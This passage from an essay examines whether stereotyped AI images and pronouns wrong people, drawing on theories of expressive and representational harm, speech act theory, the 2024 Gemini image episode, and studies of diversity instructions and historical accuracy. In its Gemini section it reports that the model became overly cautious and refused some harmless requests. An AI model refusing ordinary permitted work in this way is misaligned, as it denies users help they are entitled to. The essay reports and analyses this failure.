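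## Can a stereotyped output wrong people without changing anything?

Most of the case against mirroring depends on AI outputs influencing who enters a job, which nobody has yet shown. Another complaint doesn't require this influence. Suppose a surgeon asks an image generator for ten pictures of surgeons for a lecture, and all ten show men. She knows how many women work in surgery, isn't upset, and doesn't use the pictures. Her beliefs and career don't change. Someone could still say that the developer has wronged her, or women surgeons in general.

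### Expressive harm

An *expressive harm* is a wrong that lies in what an act or output expresses about people, apart from its further effects. In *Expressive Theories of Law* (2000), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson and the law professor Richard Pildes argue that people suffer expressive harm when others treat them according to principles that express negative or inappropriate attitudes towards them. Suppose your neighbors carelessly toss beer bottles onto your lawn. You have litter to pick up, and the neighbors have also shown that they don't care about your interests. If the wind had blown the same bottles over from their trash can, you would have the same litter but no expressive harm.

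An act can express an attitude that nobody involved feels. A law that denies Black citizens the vote expresses contempt, even if each lawmaker who passed it only wanted to please white voters. An act can also express something the person doing it hopes to hide, as when a shoplifter's furtive glances give away her plan.

For this reason, Anderson and Pildes hold that people's reported intentions don't settle what their acts express. Teenagers who honk a car horn at night only want to fetch a friend, but they express disregard for the neighbors. General opinion about what an act expresses can be wrong too. American businessmen used to compliment women at work on their looks, and most people thought this respectful. On this account it was already insulting, because men did not treat one another that way and it fitted a long practice of keeping women out of responsible positions. An interpretation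 has to make sense in light of a community's history and other practices, and people must be able to recognize it if they look carefully.

American law has sometimes treated an expressive harm as enough to make an act unlawful. Richmond, Virginia, was 52% Black in 1970, before annexation lowered the figure to 42%. The city then replaced citywide council elections with nine wards, four of which had large Black majorities. In *City of Richmond v. United States* (1975), the Supreme Court held that the annexation had no discriminatory effect on voting under this system. But it sent the case back to the lower court to determine whether the city had intended to discriminate, because an annexation with that purpose would be unlawful whatever its effect. In 2000 the Court limited this ruling to annexation cases. The case also differs from most AI stereotyping because it concerned deliberate discrimination,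 and few developers intend to exclude women from pictures.

Anderson and Pildes hold that consequences matter, since caring about people includes caring what happens to them, but that some reasons for acting are wrong whatever follows. A daughter may stay away from her mother in the hospital to avoid infecting her, but not just to spare herself an unpleasant visit. Similarly, one developer might leave an all-male default for pictures of surgeons in place for a month while testing a fix, and another might do so because it considers women surgeons not worth the trouble. The pictures are the same that month, but only the second developer shows disregard for women.

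### Demeaning people who are not hurt

Hellman (2014), in *Equal Protection in the Key of Respect*, similarly argues that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people. To demean someone is to express that they are less worthy of concern or respect, and to have the power to put them down. Hellman compares this with giving orders, where a boss gives an order even if the employee refuses to obey, but an employee who barks at the boss has only made a rude request.

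This account explains how an act can wrong someone without hurting them. When Rosa Parks refused to give up her bus seat, the city of Montgomery did not humiliate her, and its segregation law may not have affected her sense of self-worth. Hellman argues that the law still demeaned her. Likewise, the surgeon may still have a legitimate complaint even though she is self-confident.

Critics also need different evidence depending on whether they object to a practice's meaning or its effects. In *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision against school segregation, Chief Justice Earl Warren cited research showing that segregation made Black children feel inferior. That was a claim about effects, so it needed data. If the wrong lies in what segregation expresses, a judge has to interpret the practice instead. Critics of AI pictures could likewise object to what the pictures express. They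 would no longer have to measure the pictures' influence, but they would need a convincing interpretation.

The surgeon pictures are a harder case than the buses. Segregated seating plainly expressed that Black passengers were inferior, partly because so many other laws did. Hellman notes that seating teenagers at the back of a school bus does not express that they are inferior. Women have a history of exclusion from surgery, so showing ten male surgeons has a different significance from showing ten left-handed ones. But the pictures could express that surgeons are usually men without expressing that women matter less. Hellman reports a similar worry from the philosopher Hanoch Sheinman, who pointed out that people can believe in traditional gender roles without thinking that women have less moral worth.

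She responds by describing a second kind of disrespect, giving too little weight to someone's interests. A child who leaves dirty dishes all over the kitchen shows disrespect for the parent who has to cook there, although the dishes don't symbolize anything. A developer who knows that its system never draws women surgeons and doesn't bother with an easy fix behaves in much the same way.

However, Hellman thinks that such neglect demeans people only when a lot is at stake, such as their ability to work or marry. If the pictures don't influence anyone's career, the surgeon lacks a usable slide but has lost little else. This version of the complaint is therefore weaker without good evidence that the pictures affect careers.

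It is also unclear whether the developer has the kind of power Hellman means. The developer cannot fire or jail the surgeon, but Hellman's idea of power covers what someone is able to do, whether or not it succeeds, and includes the ability to mock. She thinks a hotel that turns away a Black traveler demeans him more forcefully than a homeowner who refuses to rent him a room, because the hotel has more power in society. A company whose pictures reach millions of people is more like the hotel.

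### Representational harm

Machine learning researchers use a related term, *representational harm*, which Kate Crawford and others introduced to the field in 2017. They contrast it with allocation harm, as when a hiring system rejects qualified women. Blodgett (2021) later defined representational harm as occurring when a system shows some social groups less favorably than others, demeans them, or fails to recognize that they exist. Researchers can use the term to object to a picture without first finding someone who lost a job. But the term leaves open whether the harm is the picture itself or its effect on people.

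Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, compare earlier attempts to sort representational harms and find that they classify different things. Katzman and colleagues (2023), who studied systems that label photographs, sorted the harms mainly by what a system does, such as stereotyping, demeaning or erasing a group. They added *reification*, which means treating social groups as natural and fixed. They also discussed assigning people to groups without their consent, which they argue can lead to representational harm but is not a representational harm in itself.

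Chien and Danks (2024) sorted harms by their effects on people's minds: changes in how people understand identity, stress from feeling threatened or powerless, and changes in how people feel about their own identity and their relationships. If the surgeon's pictures affect nobody's mind, they cause no harm on this account. A researcher using Katzman and colleagues' account could still record them as erasure without asking how anyone felt.

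### What a system does and what follows

Corvi and colleagues at Microsoft Research try to connect the two approaches with *speech act theory*, which the philosopher J. L. Austin set out in a 1962 book. The theory treats speaking as a way of doing things and distinguishes three aspects of it. Suppose a hospital receptionist tells a patient, "The surgeon will see you when he is free."

- The *locution* is the words and their order.
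- The *illocution* is what the receptionist does in saying them, which is to inform the patient and perhaps to promise an appointment.
- The *perlocution* is what happens as a result. The patient sits down to wait, and expects a man.

On this account, stereotyping, demeaning and erasing are illocutionary acts, meaning things a system does in producing an output. A system stereotypes a group when it presents the members as alike and as different from other people, and treats the trait they supposedly share, even a flattering one, as a sign of real membership. It demeans a group when it uses a supposed difference to take away the group's power or standing, for example by calling its members diseased or childish. It erases people when it ignores differences that matter, for example by denying that a certain kind of person exists.

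A set of ten pictures of male surgeons comes closest to erasure. But Corvi and colleagues consider only language, and they ask whether a system produces a certain kind of output, not how often. They expect their framework would need some changes to cover pictures or proportions. The surgeon example involves both, since one picture of a male surgeon erases nobody and any erasure lies in the whole set or in the system's usual behavior.

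For Corvi and colleagues, a representational harm occurs when an output helps to entrench a harmful social hierarchy, an arrangement that gives some groups more power, status or opportunity than others. They count entrenchment as a *first-order* effect, one that happens at the moment the system produces the output, because producing a picture of a hierarchy reproduces it. On this view, an output can do harm without influencing anyone, even though "helps to entrench" sounds like a causal claim. People's beliefs can change at that moment or later, and Corvi and colleagues call the later changes *second-order* effects.

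If entrenchment means making a hierarchy last longer, ten pictures that nobody uses don't entrench anything, and critics still need evidence of influence. If producing the pictures already counts as entrenchment, the harm is immediate, but the "effect" is just the output itself, and the account would differ little from the view that the wrong lies in the message. The phrase Corvi and colleagues use, "further cementing in the world", suggests the first meaning, but their account of when the harm occurs suggests the second.

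| Account | Where the harm lies | Can an output harm people if it influences nobody? |
|---|---|---|
| Anderson and Pildes | In the attitude that someone's treatment of others expresses | Yes |
| Hellman | In treatment that expresses lesser worth, by someone with power | Yes |
| Katzman and colleagues | In what the system does | Yes |
| Chien and Danks | In people's psychological states | No |
| Corvi and colleagues | In the entrenchment of a hierarchy | Only if producing the output counts as entrenchment |

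### Does meaning matter apart from effects?

In *Expressive theories of law*, the law professor Matthew Adler rejects theories on which the meaning of an official act helps to determine whether the act is right. He points out that people who care only about results can agree that officials should sometimes say a certain thing, because saying it may have good results, but then its meaning matters only as a cause of those results.

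He also describes how the legal scholar Cass Sunstein became less sympathetic to such theories. Some people object to trading pollution permits because it treats nature as an ordinary good with a price. Sunstein thought this was not a good objection if trading saved billions of dollars and protected the environment equally well. Critics of AI pictures can similarly ask themselves whether all-male pictures of surgeons would still be wrong if they somehow led more women to become surgeons. Anyone who answers no cares mainly about effects.

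Anderson and Pildes reply that Adler confuses expressing an attitude with communicating a message. Adler, in *Linguistic meaning, nonlinguistic "expression," and the multiple variants of expressivism*, largely accepts that the two sides are discussing different things. He had denied only that linguistic meaning matters in itself, and he neither attacks nor endorses theories about attitudes. His argument therefore counts against the complaint that the ten pictures are wrong because they convey the message "surgeons are men", if pictures can carry such a message, but not against the complaint that the developer showed disregard for women.

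We still need a reason to care about attitudes for that second complaint to hold. Anderson and Pildes mainly show that attitudes already matter in ordinary morality and American law. If your neighbors threw the bottles on their last day before moving abroad, you would probably still feel wronged, even though you had nothing more to fear from them. This suggests that we don't dislike contempt only because contemptuous people tend to cause harm later, as a skeptic might claim.

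### Can a system without attitudes express anything?

An image generator presumably has no opinion of women surgeons. Anderson and Pildes note that musicians can play sad music without feeling sad, so perhaps a picture can be sexist even if nothing that produced it has a sexist attitude. But their definition of expressive harm also requires that someone treat a person according to a principle, and nobody adopted the pattern a model learned from captioned photographs as a principle. If nobody at the company could have known about the pattern, the pictures of ten male surgeons express no attitude, just as bottles blown by the wind express no sadness.

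The company itself is a better target for the complaint. Anderson and Pildes argue that a group can have attitudes that none of its members share. For example, a block association can be friendly to a resident whom every neighbor dislikes, if the neighbors have agreed to keep personal dislikes out of its decisions. Likewise, a company can show disregard for women even if no employee feels any, for instance by having rules that always give complaints about stereotyped pictures the lowest priority. Thoughtlessness can also show disregard. Researchers have published so many tests of image generators that a developer who never checked its own could hardly claim to be unaware of the problem.

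So identical pictures may wrong the surgeon in one case and not in another. As with the four-picture sets described earlier, a system that draws women in proportion will sometimes return only men by bad luck. If a system never draws women, the all-male set results from how the developer built it or left it. Her complaint therefore depends on how the system usually behaves and on what the developer knew or should have known.

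### Can an accurate picture demean?

Hellman argues that it is not disrespectful in itself to express that someone lacks an ability, if it is true. For example, she can't sing in tune, and her daughter can gently ask her to sing softly without treating her as less worthy. Hellman uses the philosopher Stephen Darwall's distinction between *appraisal respect*, which is esteem for someone's qualities, and *recognition respect*, which is treating someone as a person whose interests count. The daughter withholds only appraisal respect. But a teacher who tells a child to mouth the words at a school concert acts wrongly, because teachers are supposed to encourage their students, and doing it in front of the class would also be cruel.

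People can insult someone with a true statement, so accuracy doesn't guarantee respect. A hospital that greeted every new woman surgeon by telling her that most surgeons are men would insult her, though the statistic is correct. A default picture is less likely to do this, since it answers an ordinary request and doesn't single anyone out.

Attempts to be inclusive can also have the opposite effect. Anderson and Pildes imagine a well-meaning government that puts up signs saying Jews are welcome at public restrooms. By drawing attention to people's religion, the signs might express unease instead of welcome. A system that put a woman in every picture of surgeons, even when the user wanted a single portrait, could seem similarly awkward.

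People also disagree about what such efforts express. In a 1995 Supreme Court case about a program that favored minority contractors, Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that such programs stamp minorities with a "badge of inferiority". Justice John Paul Stevens replied that the majority could not tell a "No Trespassing" sign from a welcome mat. Hellman cites both as arguments about respect. If two justices can read the same program as an insult and as a welcome, users will surely disagree about what default pictures express. Critics who give up the causal claim therefore replace an unproven claim about effects with a disputed interpretation that no experiment can settle.

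### Would proportional outputs escape the complaint?

Even if research eventually showed that AI pictures have no influence on careers, a developer who knows that its system leaves out women surgeons and does not care enough to fix it would still be showing them disregard. This is a reason to fix the system, but it is a much smaller wrong than segregation, because a law that decides where people may sit or study affects far more important interests.

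Proportional outputs would avoid most of this complaint because they include women surgeons and don't present all surgeons as alike. Matching an unjust workforce doesn't have to express approval of it, though critics might say it does. Publishing the same proportions in a labor survey doesn't express approval, and a developer who matches the workforce because users want realistic pictures isn't acting on contempt for anyone. The expressive argument therefore doesn't require outputs to show equal numbers of men and women.

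Matching the statistics does not solve every problem, however. If a quarter of the pictured surgeons are women but always stand behind a male colleague and hand him instruments, the pictures could demean women while matching the statistic exactly. Very small groups can also remain almost invisible. If a group makes up 1% of an occupation, about 96% of four-picture sets will include none of its members (0.99⁴). A developer who has counted the group correctly has not ignored it, but most users will never see that in the pictures they get.

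## Is a default picture or pronoun a claim about the world?

The accuracy defense works only if default outputs can be accurate or inaccurate about the workforce. A labor survey can be, because it reports figures, but a drawing of an invented doctor or a "he" in a made-up story may not report anything. If it doesn't, a developer can't defend it as accurate, and changing it isn't dishonest.

### What makes something an assertion

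An *assertion* is an act that presents something as true and makes the speaker answerable for its truth. If someone tells a guest "there is beer in the fridge," the guest can ask how the speaker knows, and the speaker then has to give a reason or take the statement back. An actor who says the same line on stage has not made an assertion.

Philosophers disagree about what entitles a person to assert something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* describes several proposed norms, including these:

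- Truth norm: assert something only if it is true.
- Knowledge norm: assert something only if you know it.
- Justification norm: assert something only if you have good reason to believe it.

Suppose you tell a friend that you have a cat at home, unaware that thieves have just stolen it. You have broken the truth and knowledge norms but not the justification norm. Early experiments suggested that most people apply the knowledge norm, but more recent ones suggest that they apply the justification norm.

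In another standard case, you tell someone with a ticket in a lottery with a great many tickets, "Your ticket did not win," before either of you has heard the result. You are almost certainly right, yet the statement seems improper. The knowledge norm explains why, since you can't know from the odds alone which ticket won. Some philosophers reply that such a statement is sometimes acceptable. The case matters here because an occupational statistic also gives only odds about any one person.

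People can also convey things they don't assert. The philosopher Paul Grice called this *implicature*. If someone asks where John spends the summer and you answer "somewhere in Canada", you imply that you don't know the exact place. The listener works this out by assuming you are being as helpful as you can.

### Can an AI system assert anything?

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue that an entity can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing something and the people it deals with can sanction it. The second requirement applies because assertion is a social practice with norms. A language model that has only learned to predict text fails the first requirement. Further training for correctness may give its outputs a descriptive function, but they argue that the model still fails the second.

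Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, wrote about earlier systems, such as those that give driving directions. He argues that such a system can be the source of an original message and can even be insincere in a limited sense. For example, a coffee company might pay engineers to make a navigation system misstate the fastest route and send drivers past its shops. But Nickel thinks it absurd to hold the computer accountable, so responsibility has to lie with a person or company, or with nobody. In what he calls *proxy speech*, the machine is like a child whose father sends her to buy flour. She chooses the bag, but he is responsible for the purchase.

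Green and Michel (2022), in *What Might Machines Mean?*, also treat machines as proxies, but they specify when a proxy performs a speech act. They imagine police robots that assess traffic offenses and inform drivers of the charges. Such a robot could make assertions for the police department, as long as what it said fell within the department's commitments. They claim only that such machines are possible, not that any exist. Simpler machines can give information in words without asserting anything, which Green and Michel call *verbal signaling*.

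Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that the outputs lack even literal meaning because the models lack the necessary intentions. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) proposes a middle category for chatbots, "proto-assertors". Marsili argues that machine outputs meet some conceptions of assertion better than others. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* questions whether proxies solve the problem of responsibility, because people in conversation make commitments to one another.

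On the proxy view, it matters what the developer has committed itself to. A company that promotes its chatbot as a source of employment facts has arguably committed itself to the chatbot's answer when a user asks what share of engineers are women. Offering an image generator probably doesn't commit a company to any view about the gender of doctors. A default picture is therefore less likely than an answer to a factual question to be an assertion by the developer.

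Nickel also suggests that people can interpret a machine's words by asking what a human speaker would mean by them. Without deciding whether machines assert anything, we can imagine that a human illustrator, writer or translator produced the output. If even the human would not be making a claim, the system isn't either.

### One picture of a doctor

If someone asks an illustrator to draw a doctor and she draws a man in a white coat, she has made no claim about any real doctor.

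People can make claims with pictures, though. In 1997 the British newspaper *The Mirror* printed an edited photograph in which Princess Diana and Dodi Fayed seemed about to kiss. In the original, Fayed was facing another way. In *How pictures can lie* (Oxford University Press, 2019), the philosopher Emanuel Viebahn argues that the newspaper lied. On his account, people lie when they intentionally commit themselves to something they believe to be false, and they can do this without words.

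Viebahn contrasts lying with merely misleading someone. In one example, Bert plans to go to a party after work but tells Anne only, "I have to work late." If she later accuses him of lying, he can truthfully reply that he never claimed he would miss the party. The newspaper, however, could not truthfully deny having claimed that the couple were about to kiss. *An empirical perspective on pictorial lies* (Viebahn and Wiegmann, 2023) reports an experiment with 623 participants in which ordinary usage seemed to allow for lies in pictures.

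The illustrator is in a better position than Bert or the newspaper. If accused of claiming that doctors are men, she could truthfully reply that she had drawn one invented doctor, as requested. She has not implied it in Grice's sense either. A picture of a person has to show someone, so viewers can explain her choice without supposing she meant to tell them about the profession. If the client had asked for "a typical doctor", choosing a man would convey more.

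The setting can also turn the picture into a claim. Dixon (2020) argues in *Lies in art* that the norm of truthful communication does not automatically apply to artworks, but that a work's genre or the way a curator presents it can make the norm apply. Similarly, a hospital that put the drawing on its staff page would lead visitors to believe that a man who looks like this works there. The hospital would be responsible for that claim, regardless of who or what made the picture.

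A drawing in a reference book is different again, because it often shows what a kind of thing is like in general. A picture of a male doctor beside the entry "physician" might therefore express the sentence "doctors are men". Linguists call such a sentence a *generic*, meaning a general claim made without a word such as "all" or "most". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations*, a generic gives no information about how many members of the group have the property.

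The truth of a generic does not depend only on how many members of the group fit it. Leslie points out that "ducks lay eggs" seems true and "ducks are female" does not, although more ducks are female than lay eggs. "Ticks carry Lyme disease" seems true even though only about 1% of ticks carry it. Yet "books are paperbacks" seems wrong, although over 80% of books are.

If "books are paperbacks" is false even though over 80% of books are paperbacks, then "mechanical engineers are men" could be false even though 89% of mechanical engineers are men. The employment figure would then not be enough to make a picture accurate if the picture expressed this generic. A picture of a man might instead express only that some mechanical engineers are men, which is true, but a picture of a woman would express the equally true claim that some are women. Under either interpretation, accuracy gives a developer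 no reason to match the statistic.

Viewers may still conclude from the picture that doctors are usually men. In an experiment by AlDahoul and colleagues, people changed their estimates of men's share of a profession after seeing six generated pictures. But people can draw conclusions from things nobody meant as a message. If a colleague arrives with a wet umbrella, you can infer that it is raining, although she hasn't told you so.

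### Ten doctors at once

A grid of ten doctors can convey a proportion of women and men, which a picture of one doctor cannot. Whether the illustrator implies anything by that proportion depends mainly on the request.

Suppose a client asks an illustrator, "Show me who works as a doctor in this country." A helpful illustrator would choose a representative group, so ten men would imply that nearly all the country's doctors are men. If the client instead asks for ten pictures to choose from for a website, the pictures are options, and ten men would imply nothing about the share of doctors who are men. A user who types "ten doctors" into an image generator could want either, and many viewers will see the pictures without knowing what the user asked for.

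Even a representative grid can imply only a rough proportion. If 40% of doctors were women (an invented figure) and a system drew each doctor independently in that proportion, about 25% of its ten-doctor grids would show exactly four women, and about 67% would show between three and five. If each grid were a claim about the exact share, a system that mirrored the workforce perfectly would make a false claim about three times out of four.

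A grid with five women would therefore hardly mislead anyone about these doctors, but it could mislead people about American mechanical engineers, 11.2% of whom are women. A system that mirrored that figure would show at least two women in about 31% of its grids, but at least five in only about one in 370. A viewer who took an evenly split grid as representative would greatly overestimate the share of women in the field.

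An illustrator who supplied such a grid as a portrait of the profession would mislead her client if she knew the real figure. It is less clear whether she would be lying, since she could say, as Bert might, that she never claimed half of all engineers were women. A caption such as "who works in mechanical engineering today" would make that reply much less convincing.

### "The doctor said he"

If a fictional story contains the sentence "The doctor said he would call tomorrow", and "he" refers to the doctor, the pronoun makes this character a man, just as another sentence might make him tall. The writer is not claiming anything about the real world or implying how many doctors are men, though readers who meet many such characters may form expectations about doctors.

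In a report about a real event, the same pronoun can be wrong. Suppose an AI system summarizes a phone call for a patient's records and writes "he" for a doctor who was a woman. The sentence takes for granted, without asserting, that the doctor is a man. Philosophers call this *presupposition*. A common test is whether the suggestion remains when the sentence is negated. "The doctor did not say he would call tomorrow" still suggests that the doctor is a man.

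Occupational statistics cannot justify this "he". If the system's only evidence is that most doctors are men, "he" is a guess, like telling a lottery player, from the odds alone, that her ticket lost. If the guess is right, it satisfies the truth norm but not the knowledge norm. The same is true for the engineer, even though 89% of mechanical engineers are men.

A sentence such as "The doctor must protect his patients' privacy" can also be about doctors in general. Leslie, in *Generics*, notes that English generics can take this form, as in "the dog is a mammal". The writer may be following an old convention in which "his" includes women, or may be picturing a man. Either way, the sentence states a duty and makes no claim about how many doctors are men.

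### A translation from Turkish

The Turkish sentence *o bir doktor* means that someone is a doctor. The pronoun *o* can mean "he", "she" or "it", so a translator who writes "he is a doctor" adds a gender that the Turkish speaker did not specify.

Nickel classifies machine translators as media, because they pass on existing messages instead of creating new ones. English readers will therefore attribute the "he" to the Turkish speaker. The usual standard for a translation is whether it preserves the original meaning, and labor statistics are irrelevant to that. If the previous sentence mentions the speaker's sister and *o* refers to her, the correct translation is "she", even if nearly all doctors are men.

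When nothing in the text shows the person's gender, a system that picks a pronoun is guessing about a real person, and a wrong guess could matter in a medical or legal document. As in the earlier example of guessing one worker's gender, always choosing the majority gender would be right more often than choosing each gender in proportion to its share of the workforce.

In 2018 Google Translate began to show both a feminine and a masculine translation for some gender-neutral phrases. For the Turkish *o bir doktor*, it offered "she is a doctor" and "he is a doctor". The user could choose the right one or see that the Turkish doesn't specify a gender. This works well for a short sentence but becomes impractical for longer texts, because a story about three people of unspecified gender would need eight versions.

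### Accuracy without a claim

Many default outputs, then, make no claim about the workforce. A developer cannot defend a picture of a male engineer as true, and critics cannot call it false, since nobody has used it to state anything. Changing the default to a woman is not a lie either, because lying requires asserting something one disbelieves. Viebahn reports in *What does it take to tell a lie?* that most philosophers accept this requirement.

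Defenders of mirroring can reply that pictures can be realistic without being claims. Readers may value a novel for being true to life even though its author asserts none of it, and many users likewise seem to want pictures that resemble the world they know. This defense is reasonable, but it depends on what users want. It therefore doesn't show that honesty requires developers to match the statistics, and it gives users who want something else no reason to accept pictures that do.

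When a set of pictures does imply a proportion, every policy for choosing the pictures should meet the same standard of honesty. Showing equal numbers of men and women can mislead viewers about mechanical engineering, and so can showing only men. The honest choice is then a set that roughly matches the workforce the user asked about.

What developers say about their defaults can also change how people should interpret them. If a company announces that "our pictures reflect the real workforce", it invites users to treat a set of pictures as representative. It is then responsible for any mismatch and cannot dismiss an all-male set as "just pictures". Users have less reason to infer proportions from a set if the company says it varies the people shown for other reasons.

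### Singular "they"

Writers of English can often avoid the choice by using "they" for one person. "The doctor said they would call tomorrow" leaves the doctor's gender unspecified. Summaries and translations can use this wording when the gender is unknown, without printing two versions.

Language models have seldom used "they" when a prompt mentions an occupation. In *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)*, Shan, Diana and Zhou (2025) gave 22 models prompts such as "My friend is a doctor" and counted the pronouns in each model's continuation. The prompts covered 80 occupations, half of them male-dominated and half female-dominated. "They" rarely made up more than 10% of a model's pronouns. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, tested in May 2025, used "she" 72% of the time, "he" 26% and "they" 2%. When the prompts described hobbies or personality instead of a job, it used "they" roughly 30% of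 the time.

The 80 jobs included equal numbers of male-dominated and female-dominated ones, so a model that mirrored the workforce would probably have used "he" and "she" about equally often overall. Claude's 72% therefore doesn't look like mirroring, although an average over all the jobs cannot show which ones had the extra uses of "she". Shan and colleagues scored models against an even spread of pronouns, including rare ones such as "xe", so a model that mirrored the workforce perfectly would have lost points. Their stated reason for leaving "they" out of this score is that most models produced it very often, which is hard to reconcile with the low shares they report for occupations.

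In their prompts, the choice can also matter more than it does in a story, because a user who writes "my friend is a doctor" is usually talking about a real person, whose gender the user knows and the model does not. If the model replies with "she", it may be wrong about the friend, and employment figures can't correct that. The model can avoid the mistake by using "they", repeating "your friend", or asking the user.

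"They" has drawbacks too. In "the doctor told the nurses they were late", it is unclear who was late. Some people use "they" as their own pronoun, so readers may read it as a fact about the person instead of a sign that the writer doesn't know the person's gender. And if the text has already identified the doctor as a woman, switching to "they" drops a fact the reader already had.

Pictures have no equally simple equivalent of a neutral pronoun, since most portraits look like a man or a woman. Even when a text uses a neutral pronoun for a doctor, readers who expect doctors to be men may imagine a man.

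## Where should honesty about current facts limit correction?

If most default pictures aren't claims about the workforce, a developer can vary the people in them without lying. But some requests are for factually accurate pictures, and a system that varies gender or race in every picture will get those wrong, as Google's Gemini chatbot did in February 2024.

### The Gemini pictures

On February 22, Google stopped Gemini from generating any pictures of people, three weeks after adding image generation with Imagen 2. Users had shown that it drew German soldiers of the Second World War as people of several races. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* described historically inaccurate pictures that often left out white people.

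Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained the decision the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to avoid violent or sexually explicit pictures and depictions of real people, and to show a range of people because its users live all over the world. He suggested that someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity, but that someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get what they asked for.

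Raghavan said that the tuning did not allow for requests that clearly should not produce a range of people, and that over time the model had become so cautious that it refused some harmless requests. Google kept the feature off, including for pictures of football players, and promised to test it extensively before turning it back on.

Raghavan did not describe the tuning in technical detail, but a test of a rival system shows how such a fault can arise. Baum and Villasenor (2024), in *Rendering misrepresentation*, tested OpenAI's DALL·E 3 in March and April 2024. The system first used a language model to expand the user's request into a longer description, then drew the image. The description began with "a diverse group" when the request was "a group of rich people", but didn't mention diversity when the request was just "rich people".

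When Baum and Villasenor asked for "a successful person" 20 times, every picture seemed to show a young white man. Even when a prompt included the word "diverse", slightly fewer than half of 20 pictures showed some variety in skin tone. If a few words trigger an instruction to vary the people shown, the instruction can miss requests where variety would make sense and still affect a request for "a group of German soldiers in 1943".

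Google apologized for applying its tuning too broadly, but kept the aim of showing a range of people in ordinary pictures. Richter and colleagues report that some legal scholars cite Gemini as a reason not to choose the people in pictures at random, since doing this well may be too complex. The case only partly supports them, because Gemini failed when Google applied variety to scenes whose participants are known. Choosing the people at random for a picture of modern football players would not cause that problem.

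### What diversity instructions cost in accuracy

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, measured how much such instructions reduced historical accuracy. They built a test from 756 groups of people who took part in historical events. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, proposed the events and then used Wikipedia passages to label which races or genders were present. Two people checked 130 entries and judged about 93% of their labels correct.

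The researchers asked DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 for pictures of each group, with and without a diversity instruction. They used two versions of the instruction, one requesting people "from diverse gender / racial groups" and one adding that anyone could have the role, regardless of gender or race. A classifier then sorted the faces by apparent gender and into seven racial categories.

One of their scores is the share of groups that a picture correctly shows or leaves out. Suppose only white people took part in an event, and the picture shows white, Black and East Asian faces. The picture correctly shows white people and leaves out four other groups, but it wrongly shows two groups, so it scores 5/7, or 71%. Leaving out a group that was there also lowers the score.

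These are the results for DALL·E 3 with the second instruction. The number of extra groups is the researchers' diversity score multiplied by the seven racial categories:

| Request | Racial categories right | Extra racial groups per picture | Gender categories right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No diversity instruction | 64.9% | 1.3 | 78.4% |
| Diversity instruction | 56.4% | 2.2 | 69.7% |
| Diversity instruction plus facts from Wikipedia | 69.5% | 1.0 | 79.3% |

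The researchers' instruction reduced accuracy by almost nine percentage points for both race and gender. But DALL·E 3 was often wrong without it, so removing it would not have made the pictures accurate. Even without the instruction, the pictures showed more racial groups than had been present, though the system's own rewriting of requests may have added some of them, and the classifier may have misjudged some faces.

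Wan and colleagues' most striking figure is a 182% increase in the gap between diversity in the pictures and in the real events. This is an average of relative changes, and most of it comes from gender, where the gap started small and roughly quadrupled. The gap for race grew by 50% to 63%. One set of gender results for DALL·E 3 is identical to a set for Stable Diffusion, which may be a copying error.

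The instructions increased racial diversity in 55% of cases. Accuracy fell in 64% of those cases, but not in the rest. In some of the rest, the real participants may have been more diverse than the people DALL·E 3 would otherwise have drawn.

For the last row of the table, a language model read Wikipedia passages about the participants and added the relevant facts to the request. This removed the loss of accuracy, but the test favors the method because the correct answers also came from Wikipedia, through the same kind of search. Telling a language model to think step by step without giving it the passages did not help with gender. Even after working out that only men took part in an event, the model could still plan how to include women.

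Both image generators are old, so the percentages may not hold for current systems. The test also covers only past events, whose participants are already fixed. It does not show that a picture of a woman is a less accurate answer to "draw an engineer".

### Pictures that suggest the problem is solved

Pictures of modern workers that show equal numbers of men and women can mislead in a less obvious way. Someone who sees as many female as male engineers in such pictures for years might conclude that women no longer face obstacles in engineering.

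Research on British vets suggests why that could matter. Women were 5% of the country's vets in 1960 but more than half by 2017. *In some professions, women have become well represented, yet gender bias persists* (Begeny, Ryan and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment with 254 people who had management experience in the profession. Each was sent a performance review of a vet, identical except that the vet was called either Mark or Elizabeth. They rated the vet's competence and suggested a salary, then said whether they thought discrimination against women in the profession was still a problem.

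About 45% of the managers thought discrimination against women was no longer happening. Among those who held this view fairly strongly, managers who read about Mark suggested a salary £2,564 a year higher (about 8%; 95% confidence interval £947 to £4,182) than those who read about Elizabeth. Managers who thought discrimination continued suggested similar salaries for both.

The experiment does not show that this belief caused the pay gap. The researchers randomly assigned the vet's name but not the managers' beliefs, and someone who undervalues women may also be more inclined to deny discrimination. Begeny and colleagues distinguish people who sincerely infer from rising numbers of women that bias has ended from people who deny bias because they oppose equality. Pictures could plausibly mislead the first group, but the second would hold the same view without them.

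To apply the finding to AI, we would need evidence for three steps:

1. Pictures with equal numbers raise people's estimates of women's share of a job.
2. A higher estimate makes them think discrimination has ended.
3. That belief makes them treat women worse.

The experiment by AlDahoul and colleagues supports the first step, at least for a few minutes. Nobody seems to have tested the second with AI pictures, and Begeny and colleagues call for experiments that vary people's beliefs about how many women work in a profession. In the French classroom visits, students who learned that men outnumber women in science also became more likely to say that women face discrimination there. Hiding the imbalance might therefore have the opposite effect, but the visits covered much more than the numbers.

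Even if the third step is entirely causal, the effect of pictures could be small. In the vet experiment, the pay gap grew by about £935 for each point on a seven-point scale of belief that discrimination was over. Pictures that moved a manager by a tenth of a point would add about £93 a year to the gap. Managers in engineering also know who works in their own office, so pictures are more likely to mislead outsiders, such as a donor deciding whether to keep funding scholarships for female engineers.

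Matching the workforce would not avoid this problem either, because an accurate set of pictures of British vets would show more women than men, and a viewer could draw the same mistaken conclusion about discrimination. The vet study is therefore a reason to be careful about what people infer from numbers, but it only weakly supports preferring one share of women in the pictures over another.

### When someone relies on the output for a fact

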